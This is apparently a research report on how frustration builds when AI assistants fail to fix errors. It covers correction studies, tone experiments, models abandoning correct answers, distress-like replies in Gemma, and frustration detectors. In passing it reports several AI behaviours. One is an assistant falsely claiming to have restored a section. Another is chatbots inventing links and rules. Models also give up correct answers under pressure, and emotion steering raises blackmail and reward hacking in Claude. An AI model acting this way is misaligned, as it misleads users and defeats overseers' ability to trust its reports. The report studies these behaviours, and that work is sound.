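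Speakers generally prefer to let others fix their own mistakes, and when they step in, they often soften the correction by phrasing it as a question. *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister* (Erdal, 2025), a thesis on how people respond to chatbots' errors, traces this cooperation to what the sociologist Harold Garfinkel called trust conditions. Each person assumes the other is competent, is sincere, can explain a remark if asked, and will help clear up trouble.

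When several attempts to correct a misunderstanding fail, people stop assuming that the replies make sense. Garfinkel observed this in the 1960s with ELIZA, a simple chatbot that turned users' statements into questions. People could make sense of its replies until they tried to fix a misunderstanding and got stock replies that didn't address their corrections. They then judged ELIZA incompetent and reinterpreted the earlier replies that had seemed to make sense.

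With machines, people do most of the repair work themselves. Erdal describes a 2022 experiment in which a robot called Pepper gave older people a spoken health survey. Misunderstandings occurred in all 36 interviews, more than 300 in total. Participants repeated their answer more loudly and distinctly 239 times and rephrased it 51 times.

Some participants eventually gave up on being understood. One answered "a ten", got no response, and tried "ten", which the robot Pepper heard as "naught". When Pepper asked again, the participant said "nine", which was false but allowed the survey to continue.

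### Corrections in chatbot conversations

Erdal looked for similar behaviour in WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Erdal searched the English conversations without code for messages containing words such as "wrong", and for consecutive replies that began with an apology. In 24 of the conversations found, a user kept objecting to an error over several turns. Erdal analysed six of these closely.

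In one conversation, a user asked for a link to a laptop maker's support page and got a dead one. The user quoted the error message and added, "I think that link is wrong". After a second dead link, the user dropped the "I think" but suggested trying the company's Japanese website. After a third, the user sent the complaint that gives the thesis its title and asked for nothing more. The earlier corrections contained information the chatbot could use, while the complaint only expressed disappointment.

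Anger doesn't always make a message less useful, however. Another user pasted in some lines from a hymn, and the chatbot named the wrong one. The user replied "thats not the right song" and then "thats wrong", without saying what the right song was. After another wrong guess, the user typed "THE HYMN IS BABYLON IS FALLEN". Erdal interprets the capitals as shouting, but this message was also the first to include the answer. (The chatbot apologised and then denied that the lines came from that hymn.)

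A third user gave more detailed corrections. They asked about a Canadian court case in which a patient had won the right to refuse treatment, and the chatbot described a woman sterilised without her consent. The user repeated the name of the case, got much the same answer, and opened a new conversation 29 seconds later. After two short corrections failed there, the user pasted in 175 words from a published account of the case, and the chatbot's next version followed that account. Eleven hours later, the user returned to that conversation for more help, presumably because it now contained the right facts.

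Some users changed their view of the chatbot's motives. One had treated a series of dead download links as mistakes, but then asked, "Are these fake websites you made?" The chatbot said yes and apologised for misleading them, which gave the user a reason to see the links as lies. The user sent an insult and left. The case is unusual because this user had earlier told the chatbot to play a character that makes up answers. But a model has no memory of why it wrote an earlier reply, and a confession is simply a plausible response to an accusation.

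Others tested the chatbot or quietly left. One user had already looked up a passage of ancient Greek literature and found that the chatbot's quotation wasn't in it. They asked for the full passage anyway, apparently to see what would happen. When the chatbot supplied a longer version of the invented text, they left without comment.

These cases show a range of responses, but not how common each one is. Erdal picked the six conversations for their analytical interest and could not ask the users what they felt. The search also missed anyone who left after one failed correction. The chatbots are also out of date. Dead links are probably rarer now that many assistants can search the web, though users' habits have probably changed less.

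### Speech recognition errors that fed on themselves

Oviatt, Levow and colleagues (1998) described a loop of this kind among people speaking to computers in *Modeling global and focal hyperarticulation during human–computer error resolution*, calling it a cycle of recognition failure. When a computer mishears them, speakers tend to slow down, pause more and over-pronounce, which is known as hyperarticulation. This response is sensible because over-pronounced speech is easier for people to understand, including people with impaired hearing.

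Over-pronouncing words after an error was less sensible with the speech recognisers of the time. They compared sounds with patterns learned from recordings, mostly of people speaking normally with no errors to react to. Over-pronounced speech matched those patterns less well, so a speaker's response to one failure could help cause the next.

Oviatt and colleagues studied the speaker's part in failed corrections with a simulated system that made errors on purpose. They compared how people said the same words immediately before and after an error, so the difficulty of the phrase can't explain the differences. In an earlier experiment by Oviatt, MacEachern and Levow, repeated phrases took 12% longer on average and contained 92% more pauses, and total pause time rose by 75%.

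That experiment also compared error rates of 6.5% and 20% of utterances. Speech slowed by about the same amount at both rates. At 20%, people also pronounced consonants more carefully, stumbled less and ended on a falling pitch, which they did not do at 6.5%. This is good evidence that failures change how people phrase a correction, at least out loud. But because the errors were simulated, the experiments couldn't show whether a real recogniser would have done worse with the altered speech.

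Levow's *Characterizing and Recognizing Spoken Corrections in Human-Computer Dialogue* (1998) fills part of this gap with data on 7,752 utterances from a field trial of a telephone system for email, calendars and weather reports. Recognition failed 16% of the time after a success and 44% of the time after a failure. The four studies of chatbot and coding logs don't make this comparison.

Levow suggests that the gap results from a change in speaking style. The recordings partly support this, since people who repeated the same words after an error took longer to say them and paused more. But differences in task difficulty could produce a similar gap, as they did in the invented mix of easy and hard tasks, where the failure rate was 15% after a success and 40% after a failure. A recogniser that can't handle a particular surname will probably fail again however calmly the user repeats it.

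In *Characterizing and Predicting Corrections in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2006), Litman, Hirschberg and Swerts analysed 152 phone calls in which students asked a computer about train times. The students audibly over-pronounced 52% of their corrections and 12% of their other utterances. The system misheard 70% of the over-pronounced corrections and 52% of their other corrections.

That 18-point gap is substantial, but over-pronunciation may not have caused all of it, since people may over-pronounce most when repeating the phrases that are hardest to recognise. The system also misheard about half of the corrections that didn't sound over-pronounced, so many of its errors had other causes.

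Litman and colleagues also followed chains of corrections that all stemmed from one original error.

| Position in the chain | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of corrections | 311 | 143 | 84 | 49 | 25 | 15 |
| Error rate | 43% | 57% | 63% | 51% | 60% | 87% |

The early rise could mean that the loop is getting worse, but the difficulty effect would also produce it, because easily fixed errors drop out of the chain early, leaving the harder ones. After the third correction, there are too few cases to show a clear trend.

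As a chain of corrections went on, callers spoke at a higher pitch, more slowly and more softly. But listeners didn't rate later corrections as more over-pronounced than earlier ones, so the cycle that Oviatt and colleagues describe didn't necessarily intensify with each attempt.

Callers disliked having to make corrections. When one version of the system asked them to confirm everything it had heard, they made an average of 1.3 corrections per task. They made 4.6 with another version, which confirmed details only in passing. The first version took slightly more turns (13.4 against 11.7), but callers rated their willingness to use it again at 3.5 out of 5, compared with 2.6 for the second. The versions also differed in how freely callers could speak, so corrections may not account for the whole difference.

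### What carries over from speech to text

The physical part of the cycle doesn't carry over to typed messages, because typing "JUST PUT IT BACK" in capitals doesn't blur or stretch the words. If the user's tone makes the next answer worse, it must do so in some other way, which researchers can test by varying the wording of requests.

The best way to phrase a correction may even be the opposite with a language model. In the train system, corrections that added information had an error rate of 90%, compared with 45% for plain repetitions. The system accepted only certain answers at each point and had no rules for handling corrections, which probably made the longer ones fail more often. A language model accepts any wording, so extra detail can help, as it did for the user who pasted in the account of the court case.

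When a correction fails, users repeat the same words, sometimes in capitals, as if the assistant had not heard them. They carry this habit over from other machines.

How people correct a machine also depends on its reply. When the train system said it hadn't understood and asked callers to repeat themselves, 59% of their corrections were plain repetitions. When it had misheard them without detecting the error, only about a third were, and callers more often shortened what they had said. Similarly, the user with the hymn rejected two wrong sets of lyrics without offering the right ones, then pasted them in as soon as the chatbot asked. In turn 2 of the example session, the assistant falsely said that it had restored section 3, which gave the user no hint of what had gone wrong or what information might help.

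Starting again may also work differently in a chat than on the phone. An automated train enquiry system misheard 77% of utterances when callers restarted an enquiry, compared with 65% when they began a new task. Starting a new chat removes the failed replies from the context, so it could help even if the user repeats the request word for word.

### Why a failed remedy makes people angrier

The speech studies measure what people say more closely than what they feel. Customer-service research covers feelings more fully. In *The Service Encounter* (1990), Bitner, Booms and Tetreault collected 699 accounts of memorable encounters from customers of airlines, hotels and restaurants. About 43% of the bad experiences and about 23% of the good ones concerned how staff responded to a service failure, such as a lost booking. A failure could therefore leave a good memory if staff handled it well.

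Later researchers trace to this study the term "double deviation", which means a failure followed by a failed remedy. Memories like these can't prove that failed remedies add to the anger, because serious faults are both more annoying and harder to fix. But later work suggests several reasons why failed remedies would add to it.

One response to a failed correction is blame. A first fault can look like an accident, but after a complaint, the company knows about the problem. In *When Do Customers Offer Firms a "Second Chance" Following a Double Deviation?*, Joireman, Grégoire and colleagues (2013) found that customers who thought the company was selfish were angrier and more inclined to seek revenge, while those who thought it meant well were more open to reconciliation. The user who asked about fake websites seems to have made a similar judgement about a chatbot's motives.

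Customers also judge how fairly a complaint was handled, based on the result, the procedure, and how the staff treated them. In a 2010 meta-analysis of complaint satisfaction, Orsingher, Valentini and de Angelis found that the result mattered most, followed by personal treatment, while the procedure had only a weak effect. In turn 3 of the example, the assistant apologised at greater length but restored only half of section 3. If the user judges the assistant as customers judge companies, the longer apology won't make up for the missing half.

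When a correction fails, the user has also wasted the effort of finding the error, describing it and checking the result, and must do it all again. This fits the experiment by Eben and colleagues, in which an obstacle frustrated people more when they had already put more work into the task.

### The recovery paradox

Some researchers have argued that a well-handled failure can leave customers happier than no failure, an effect they call the service recovery paradox. If this were true of AI assistants, an early mistake might not harm the user's mood as long as the first correction worked.

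The evidence for the paradox is mixed. In *Service Recovery Paradox*, a meta-analysis, De Matos, Henrique and Rossi (2007) found that a good recovery raised customers' satisfaction above that of customers who had experienced no failure. But they found no significant effect on whether customers planned to buy again, what they would tell others, or how they saw the company. A customer can be pleased with how staff handled a problem and still doubt that the company is reliable.

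The benefit also seems to disappear when failures repeat. In *A Longitudinal Study of Complaining Customers' Evaluations of Multiple Service Failures and Recovery Efforts*, Maxham and Netemeyer (2002) surveyed complaining customers over time and found that a satisfactory recovery could produce the paradox after one failure, but not after two. This finding is more relevant to frustration loops than the average effect is, because the user has already seen several failures by the time the assistant gets something right.

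These results don't transfer directly to AI assistants. An airline can offer a refund or send the customer to a different employee, while an assistant can usually offer only another reply. The anger may be milder with an assistant, because a bad reply may waste a minute of the user's time, while a lost booking can ruin a holiday. But the system that made the mistake is also the one that fails to fix it, so the user learns more about its limits than a hotel guest learns about a hotel from one unhelpful receptionist.

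### Human-like chatbots and angry customers

In *Blame the Bot*, Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues (2022) analysed a large set of customers' chatbot conversations from a telecommunications company and ran four experiments. When customers arrived angry, a chatbot with human features, such as a name and an avatar, left them less satisfied than a plainer one. It also lowered their opinion of the company and their intention to buy from it again. Customers who weren't angry showed no such effect.

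Crolic and colleagues attribute the difference to expectations. People expect more from a chatbot that seems human, so they are more disappointed when it can't solve the problem, and angry customers react badly to that disappointment. This fits the definition of frustration as the loss of something a person expected.

The finding suggests that the same failure may feel worse in turn 4 of a loop than in turn 1, because the user is already angry by then. This is an inference, since the customers in the study were angry before they used the chatbot, usually about something else, and the study measured their opinions rather than the wording of their next message. The study also predates ChatGPT, and people who use an assistant every day may have a more accurate idea of what it can do, even if it sounds human.

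The user who complained about the laptop links called the chatbot both "a robot" and "mister". Erdal argues that some users see a chatbot both ways, as a faulty tool that still owes them an explanation. Removing the avatar won't remove all of these users' disappointment, because they also expect a tool to work.

### Persisting, shouting and giving up

The largest body of evidence on users of general-purpose assistants comes from Potts and Sudhof, who found more failures in conversations with skilled users than with unskilled ones. In their study, a language model classed 93% of the most skilled users' conversations as collaborative, meaning that the user checked the answers and refined the request. It classed under 1% of the least skilled users' conversations this way, and these users most typically accepted whatever the assistant produced.

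The difference affected which failures were visible. In failed conversations with the most skilled users, the user's reaction made the failure plainly visible 59% of the time, compared with 12% for the least skilled. The most skilled users also brought harder tasks, averaging 3.1 on a five-point complexity scale, compared with 1.5 for the least skilled.

Persistence led to both good and bad outcomes. Conversations with highly skilled users were over-represented among both partial recoveries, in which the user and assistant fixed some of the problem, and death spirals, in which the user kept correcting the assistant and nothing improved. The least skilled users were more likely to leave without saying anything.

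The study doesn't show that skill caused the recoveries. The model rated each user's skill from the same conversation it used to identify failures, and refining a request over several messages counted as a sign of skill. Users who objected were therefore rated as more skilled partly because they objected. Failures classed as wholly visible also couldn't be labeled as partial recoveries, so the study can't show how often a correction worked after an earlier one had failed. The conversations date from May 2023 to July 2025, and none involved a model newer than GPT-4.1-mini.

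People can also rephrase and give up in the same conversation, as users in the older coding data did when they reworded a request once and then left.

Evidence about shouting and swearing is weaker. Parloa, a company that sells AI agents for customer service, commissioned a survey of 1,001 American adults in 2026. *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that more than half admitted trying to get around a chatbot. It also reports that 43.9% yell "human" or "person" on the phone and 17% swear. The article's wording suggests that the 43.9% is a share of those who try to get around the chatbot, so as few as 22% of everyone surveyed may yell these words, but its summary says that most Americans do.

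In the same survey, 25.9% of customers said their biggest complaint was a bot that didn't understand them, slightly more than the 22.8% who named long waits. Parloa has an interest in this result because it sells bots that it presents as better. Respondents were also describing their own behaviour from memory, mostly on phone calls to companies, where they may have been angry from the start. Some may have yelled "human" because it is the quickest way to reach a person on many phone lines, rather than because they had lost their temper.

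None of these sources measures whether typed messages usually get shorter or ruder after a failed correction. The conversations Erdal analysed include both shorter and longer messages.

### Whether the second premise holds

There is good evidence from customer service that people resent a failed remedy, for reasons that also apply to AI assistants. The evidence for assistants is thinner because logs record what users typed, not how they felt. Some users, especially those who expected to need several drafts, will be less upset than a typical hotel guest after a failed remedy.

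The weaker claim about writing, that failed corrections often change the next message, is also true. The speech experiments show that errors can cause such changes even when the words stay the same. But a frustration loop requires changes that make the next answer worse, and many of the changes in these studies would probably help. Some people add missing facts, paste in a source or open a new session. Others drop useful details, argue about the cause of the mistake or stop asking for anything. No study here shows whether helpful or harmful changes are more common in text.

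An experiment could test how a failed correction affects the way people ask for the next one. Researchers could give people the same document to edit and plant two unrelated errors in the assistant's first draft. The assistant would fix the first error for half of the participants, and for the other half it would falsely claim to have fixed it. The researchers would then compare the detail and tone of the two groups' requests to fix the second error. Because both groups would be asking for the same thing, any average difference would come from the failed correction.

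In the example, "JUST PUT IT BACK" was angrier than the user's message in turn 2, but a calm message that was just as vague could also have led the assistant to restore the whole report.

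## Whether an angry user gets worse answers

The third premise of the argument for compounding is that the messages people write after a failed correction get worse answers. An angry message could cause this in three ways. Its hostile wording might make the model less accurate. Repeated rejection might lead the model to abandon a correct answer. Or the model might start producing text that reads as distress, and do worse work as a result.

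### Separating hostility from information

An angry correction often differs from a calm one in content as well as tone. "JUST PUT IT BACK" is both hostile and vague. But a blunt message can also be more useful than a polite one. "No, section 3 is still the rewritten version" is more informative than "Could you possibly take another look?"

To measure the effect of anger, an experimenter has to vary hostility and information separately. The user in the example could have sent any of these four messages in turn 4.

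| | Adds nothing new | Says what to do |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | "Section 3 is still wrong. Please fix it." | "Please replace section 3 with the text from my first message." |
| Angry | "SECTION 3 IS STILL WRONG. FIX IT." | "REPLACE SECTION 3 WITH THE TEXT FROM MY FIRST MESSAGE." |

If hostility makes answers worse, angry messages should get worse answers than calm ones, whether or not they add new information. If the cause is missing information, messages that add nothing new should get worse answers, whatever their tone. Most tone experiments try to vary only the hostility, but some accidentally change the instructions too.

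### Polite and rude versions of the same question

Rudeness seemed to help in an early experiment. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) gave GPT-4o 50 multiple-choice questions in five tones. It got 84.8% right when the prompts were very rude and 80.8% when they were very polite, a difference of two questions. Dobariya and Kumar (2026) ran a 50-question test again in February 2026 for a second paper with the same main title, and the gap almost vanished, with scores of 82.6% and 82.2%.

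Other results weakly suggest that rudeness makes answers worse. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) compared very rude prompts with neutral or very polite ones. The very rude prompts did worse in 27 of 36 comparisons and better in five. Only some of the differences were statistically significant, and these were small, such as 3.1 points in philosophy and 1.9 in law.

The second *Mind Your Tone* paper also used a larger set of 570 exam questions from 57 subjects, with seven tones ranging from flattery to threats. Two months later, *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Dobariya, 2026) tested the same four models on 570 questions from the same exam, but told them to reason step by step. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to neutral prompts, in percentage points.

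| Model | Very rude, May | Threatening, May | Very rude, July | Threatening, July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.1 | −2.0 | +0.3 | +0.9 |
| GPT-5-nano | −4.4 | −11.1 | +0.6 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.6 | +1.3 | −2.4 | −1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | −3.9 | −6.7 | −2.3 | −1.2 |

Hostility had no consistent effect in these tests. Threats lowered GPT-5-nano's score by 11 points in May but made almost no difference in July, while Gemini 2.5 Flash went from doing slightly better under threats to doing slightly worse. In July, the gap between a model's best and worst tones never exceeded three points. Step-by-step reasoning may have made the models steadier, but the researchers also changed the wording of each tone, so the cause is uncertain.

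Flattery caused Flash Lite's largest drop in May, 10 points, so the effect was not specific to hostility. Any irrelevant opening may distract a small model.

A small average effect can also hide larger effects on particular kinds of work. In May, Gemini 2.5 Flash's overall accuracy barely changed with tone, but its scores in law, formal logic and a few other subjects varied by 18 to 23 percentage points. Each subject had only ten questions, so these differences amount to about two questions per subject.

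The July prompts also mix tone with instructions. The rude version told the model not to give "any extra text" and to answer immediately, while the polite version asked it to read the question carefully. Flash Lite got 25 questions right after the neutral prompt but wrong after the rude one. In about 20 of these, it chose a plausible wrong option, often after taking a shortcut. On a question about launching something from a moving truck, it worked through the whole calculation after the neutral prompt, but after the rude one it applied the standard 45-degree rule and ignored the truck's speed.

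An instruction to hurry could explain such shortcuts even without the insult. It isn't a complete explanation, because Flash Lite's replies to rude prompts averaged 35% longer than its replies to neutral ones. The rude prompt must also have led to correct answers on about eight questions that were answered wrongly with the neutral prompt, since the net difference was only 17.

None of the four models is among the strongest available now. Each question was also a new request that began with the insult, with no earlier conversation. In a frustration loop, by contrast, the user is angry about something specific, which is in the conversation the model receives.

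### Anger that builds during a conversation

Two studies come closer to ordinary conversation, but neither measures whether the answers are correct. *No Universal Courtesy* (Mehta, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) collected 22,500 pairs of prompts and replies at five levels of politeness and scored the replies for qualities such as clarity, depth and toxicity. Polite prompts raised average quality by up to 11%, and impolite ones lowered it, but not in every model or language. The earlier dialogue also affected the scores.

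In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated users who grew more emotional on a schedule. The user began with mild confusion, moved on to blame and disdain, and then challenged the chatbot directly. Breakdowns became more likely as the emotion rose, with replies that were repetitive, preachy or too ready to excuse bad behaviour.

But the schedule tied emotion to the stage of the conversation, so the angriest messages always came late, and the length of the conversation could account for some of the decline. The simulated users were also defending morally doubtful conduct, and the researchers judged the chatbots on empathy and ethical guidance. A chatbot could do badly on both and still restore section 3 correctly.

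### Giving up a correct answer

A user who has caught several mistakes may start rejecting good answers too. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses a "stick-or-switch" test to check whether models keep a correct answer when someone repeatedly proposes alternatives.

The researchers use multiple-choice questions from two sets of medical exam questions and a set of real cases published in medical journals. In the first turn, the model chooses between the right answer and one wrong one. If it chooses correctly, the next message offers another wrong option and asks the model whether to keep its answer or switch. This continues until the model switches or the wrong options run out. The score is the share of questions on which the model chose the right answer at every turn. They compare this with the model's score when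 it sees all the options at once.

They tested 17 models. The table shows five of the larger ones, with scores in percent.

| Model | US exam, all at once | US exam, one at a time | Journal cases, all at once | Journal cases, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.5 | 89.8 | 78.5 | 76.2 |
| GPT-4o | 85.5 | 80.0 | 69.2 | 52.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 72.4 | 70.8 | 61.3 | 60.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6 | 56.3 | 67.2 | 37.8 |
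| Qwen 3 32B | 70.2 | 5.9 | 60.7 | 12.8 |

On the US exam, the average across all 17 models fell from 57.4% to 41.0%. Three Qwen 3 models (8B, 14B and 32B) account for more than half of that fall. Each scored about 6% on the US exam and 13% on the other two sets, close to what a coin toss at every turn would give (6.25% after four turns and 12.5% after three). Their answers may have been random, perhaps because they could not handle the format. Without these three models, the average fall is about 7.5 points instead of 16.4.

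Guo and colleagues describe the risk of switching as compounding from turn to turn, but a constant risk would produce the same decline as it accumulates. A model that chooses correctly 90% of the time at each of three turns will choose correctly at all three in 0.9³, or about 73%, of cases. The test also ends at the first switch, so it can't show whether the model would later switch back.

GPT-5.2, the newest model tested, rarely gave up a correct answer. It did much worse when the correct option was removed and the right answer became "none of the above". It chose that answer and kept to it throughout in 69.5% of US exam questions, but in only about 49% of questions in each of the other two sets. An assistant given an impossible request, such as the 800-word report, is in a similar position. It may correctly say the task can't be done, then claim to have done it after the user insists.

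Giving way is a fault only if the user is wrong, so the researchers also tested how a model that had rightly rejected one wrong option responded when the next suggestion was either correct or wrong. On the journal cases, the newer model, GPT-5.2, accepted far fewer wrong suggestions than GPT-4o (20.1% compared with 53.0%) and almost as many correct ones (92.9% compared with 94.4%).

All the challenges in this test were calm, so it measures the effect of disagreement, not of anger. In a frustration loop, the user is usually right that the last reply was wrong, and the assistant should change it. But sometimes the user rejects a section that is already correct, and false accusations like those in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* can lead even a recent model to damage good work.

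### Replies that read as distress

Some models respond to repeated rejection with text that sounds desperate. *Gemma Needs Help* measured this by giving nine models tasks and rejecting every answer. Many of the tasks were number puzzles with no valid solution, such as making 156 from 4, 6, 25 and 100 without producing 150 as an intermediate result. Others were factual questions, requests for an opinion, and prompts from real ChatGPT users.

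Each conversation lasted three to eight turns. Most rejections were plain, such as "No, that's not right. Try again." Some were aggressive, disappointed or sarcastic. The researchers collected 4,000 replies from each model, and Claude Sonnet 4 rated the most negative expression in each reply from 0 to 10. A mild apology scored 1 or 2, a reply describing the model's own failure as "horrible and terrible" scored 5 or 6, and an incoherent breakdown scored 9 or 10. A second model rated a sample of 260 replies and came within one point of Sonnet's rating on 78% of them.

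The mean score of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, rose from 1.5 in the first turn of the eight-turn puzzles to 5.5 in the last. More than 70% of its eight-turn conversations reached 5 or higher. Google's Gemini models also showed raised levels, but without the incoherent breakdowns. Fewer than 1% of conversations with models from other families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1, reached 5.

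Gemma's replies could score high without an angry user, since all the rejections in the eight-turn test were neutral. Failing the puzzle wasn't enough to raise its score, which stayed at about 1.7 throughout when the researchers replaced the rejections with messages such as "Okay" or "Continue". By the fifth turn of the test with rejections, about 80% of Gemma's replies scored at least 5 when it could see its earlier replies, compared with about 14% when it couldn't.

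In three-turn conversations, reassuring messages cut Gemma's mean score from 4.3 to 2. One of the messages said that finding a solution and proving the puzzle impossible would both be "wins". That gave the model a way to succeed at a puzzle that had no solution, which may have lowered the score more than the friendly tone did.

The scale measures expressed emotion, not the quality of the answer. The puzzles had no right answers, so calm and distraught replies were equally wrong. At the top of the scale, emotion and quality are hard to separate, because a reply full of fragments and crying faces is useless. Models also refused a few times. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, wrote that it would no longer respond to messages that just said "Wrong" or "Incorrect". Below those extremes, the experiment can't show whether a model that expresses unhappiness also performs badly.

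### How training produced the distress and reduced it

The tendency seems to come largely from post-training, the stage in which a company turns a model that continues text into one that acts as an assistant. The researchers cut off some of Gemma's frustrated replies and had different models continue them. Before post-training, Gemma, Qwen and OLMo behaved much alike. When the researchers cut the replies early, before any emotional language, 6% of the post-trained Gemma's continuations became highly frustrated, compared with 2% for Gemma before post-training. None of the continuations by the post-trained Qwen and OLMo did. The researchers didn't have the details of Google's training, so they couldn't identify what caused the difference.

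They then reduced the behaviour with a small amount of extra training. They collected calm replies to the puzzles by adding reassurance to the prompts, and paired 280 of them with frustrated replies to the same puzzles. They used direct preference optimisation to train the model to favour the calm reply in each pair. The share of replies scoring 5 or higher fell from 35% to 0.3% across all the tests, including those without puzzles, and scores on standard maths and reasoning tests didn't fall.

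Training Gemma on calm replies alone didn't work, and one version made the problem slightly worse. The method that did work was better at preventing escalating distress than at stopping it once it had begun. When the retrained model had to continue an extremely distressed reply from partway through, 38% of its continuations still scored 5 or higher.

They also checked whether the training had only taught Gemma to hide its distress. Signs of negative emotion decreased inside the model as well as in its text. They warn that this may not be true of more capable models, which could learn to stop writing about distress while still acting on it.

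### What happens inside the model

*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) describes a study in which Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic found patterns of activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 171 emotion concepts, including frustration and desperation. They artificially strengthened or weakened these patterns, a technique called steering, to test whether this changed what the model did. In an invented corporate scenario, strengthening "desperate" and suppressing "calm" raised the rate of blackmail from 22% to 72%. Steering the other way cut it to zero.

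The findings on failed coding tasks are more relevant to frustration loops. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the "desperate" signal rose as the model kept failing. Strengthening that signal led to more reward hacking, in which a model gets a passing result without doing the task as intended, while strengthening "calm" led to less. Even when the "desperate" signal was strong, the model's reasoning sometimes looked methodical while it cheated.

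This is the best evidence here that a distress-like state can worsen the work, not just the tone. But the researchers changed the signal directly, which users can't do, and the pressure in the coding tasks came from failure rather than insults. An angry message might raise the same signal, but the steering results don't establish whether it does, or by how much. If failure alone is enough to produce the effect, the results support the first premise, that failures lead to more failures, more than the third.

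None of this settles whether the model feels anything. Goldenberg and Gross argue that human emotions also reorganise attention, speed up decisions and shift motivation, and they see no such changes in Claude. They think the patterns look more like learned meanings of emotional words, but they don't rule out emotions in a future model. Luo Lab's *How Emotions Affect LLMs* calls it debatable whether such patterns can teach us anything about biological brains. *Gemma Needs Help* leaves open whether Gemma's outbursts reflect a real internal state, role-play or a habit learned from human writing.

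### Apologies without repairs

An apology often comes with a repair, and then it just adds a few seconds of reading. An apology without a repair can mislead the user, because it implies that the assistant has understood what went wrong.

One example comes from the extreme replies in *Gemma Needs Help*, where some conversations began with a question about the "De Monsa rule", which appears not to exist. After several rejections, Gemma 3 12B apologised at length for its errors and then described the rule as part of US copyright law. Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied that it didn't know of the rule, that telling it to reconsider wouldn't help, and that it wouldn't invent an answer. Claude's reply sounds less contrite, but the user can act on it by looking for a source or checking whether she has the name right.

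Apologies also tend to come with promises. Gemini 2.5 Pro called its own performance abysmal and said it was clearing away all its failed attempts so it could take a fresh look. A model can't do that, because the failed attempts stay in the context. Such a promise may make the next failure more frustrating, since it gives the user a new reason to expect success.

If the user's complaint was mistaken, an apology such as "You're absolutely right" confirms an error that never happened, and that confirmation stays in the context for the model's next reply.

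Empty apologies can remain even after the distress is removed. One of the calm replies used to retrain Gemma scored 0 for negative emotion, yet in it the model apologised repeatedly and said it felt terrible. Its "solution" had come to 139 instead of 156 and used a number the puzzle hadn't supplied. The model also identified the mistake, which is more useful to the user than regret. After several rejections, GPT-5.2 admitted that every answer it had given to a puzzle was wrong. Knowing this, the user can stop trying those answers.

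These examples show what empty apologies look like, but not how much harm they do. As in customer service, an apology probably does little to make up for not fixing the problem. But a short acknowledgement does show the user that the assistant has registered the complaint, and some people will want one.

### Whether the third premise holds

The third premise is weak as a claim about hostility. Rude wording usually changed accuracy by a few points and sometimes improved it. The largest losses came from a small model given threats that few users would write.

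Effects of this size would do little to sustain a loop. Suppose an assistant fails on one turn in five, and each failure makes the user angry enough to raise the chance of failure on the next turn by three points, to 23%. The chance that the first three turns all fail rises from 0.8% to about 1.1% (0.2 × 0.23 × 0.23). Even an 11-point penalty, the largest that threats caused in GPT-5-nano, would raise it only to 1.9%, compared with 5% in the earlier example of compounding.

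The claim that angry users get worse answers is stronger if it is about what their messages say. A message that leaves out what the user wants, demands a hurried answer or rejects correct work can lead to a worse reply, and anger may make people more likely to write such a message. A calm person who wrote the same message would probably get much the same answer. Repeated rejection may also make some models do worse by putting them into a distress-like state, but the tests in this report that used rejection to induce distress didn't measure accuracy.

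The largest remaining doubt is that the tone experiments used fresh questions. Hostility might matter more when the conversation already contains several failed drafts and apologies, because an angry message fits a pattern that the model could continue. Sending the four messages in the first table to the same assistant after the same failed draft would test this. In the example session, the replies would probably depend more on each message's content than on its tone. "REPLACE SECTION 3 WITH THE TEXT FROM MY FIRST MESSAGE" is as angry as "JUST PUT IT BACK", but it gives the assistant much less reason to undo the edits in the other five sections.

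## Detecting and measuring the loop

Measures of frustration loops can track the user's frustration, the assistant's failures, or compounding, and a good measure of one may reveal little about the others. In the example session, a search for swear words would find nothing, because even the angriest message is "JUST PUT IT BACK". A reviewer who compared each reply with the user's requests would find a failure in all four turns. Neither method would show compounding, such as whether the third reply would have been right if the second had not failed.

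Measures of user anger or repeated failure can also be high when there is no loop. A user can be furious with an assistant that has done nothing wrong, and an assistant can fail ten times on a hard task without any failure affecting the next.

### Detecting frustration

*Stupid robot, I want to speak to a human!* (Hernandez Caralt, Sekulić and colleagues, 2024) compared several frustration detectors on real conversations with a system that books appointments and directs people to the right department. Three in-house annotators labelled each of 555 conversations from a week of use as frustrated or not. Judging from the published scores, about a third were frustrated.

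The table shows each detector's precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged conversations in which the user was frustrated. Recall is the share of conversations with a frustrated user that the detector flagged.

| Detector | Text it used | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | User's messages | 100% | 1% |
| Sentiment model | Last message | 51% | 58% |
| Sentiment model | Whole conversation | 34% | 92% |
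| Emotion model | Last message | 45% | 52% |
| Breakdown detection | Features of the conversation | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-4o, no examples | Whole conversation | 74% | 96% |
| GPT-4o, two examples | Whole conversation | 92% | 66% |

The keyword list, which the company was using at the time, consisted mainly of profanity, insults and words for negative emotions. Its perfect precision means little because its recall was 1%, so it caught only one or two of roughly 180 frustrated conversations. People mostly showed frustration by repeating themselves, in messages that averaged about three words. In one example, a user who could come only after 6 p.m. was offered the next free slot anyway, and nothing in the wording was openly negative.

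The sentiment model did badly on whole conversations partly because it counted the system's apologies as negative. Its precision of 34% is about what it would have got by flagging everyone. The breakdown detector, which used hand-picked features of the conversation, was better at spotting repeated requests. The language models did best overall, and Llama 3.1 405B, an open model, scored about the same as GPT-4o. But their performance depended on context. In tests where GPT-4o was given no examples, its combined score for precision and recall fell from 0.86 to 0.67 when it saw only the last message.

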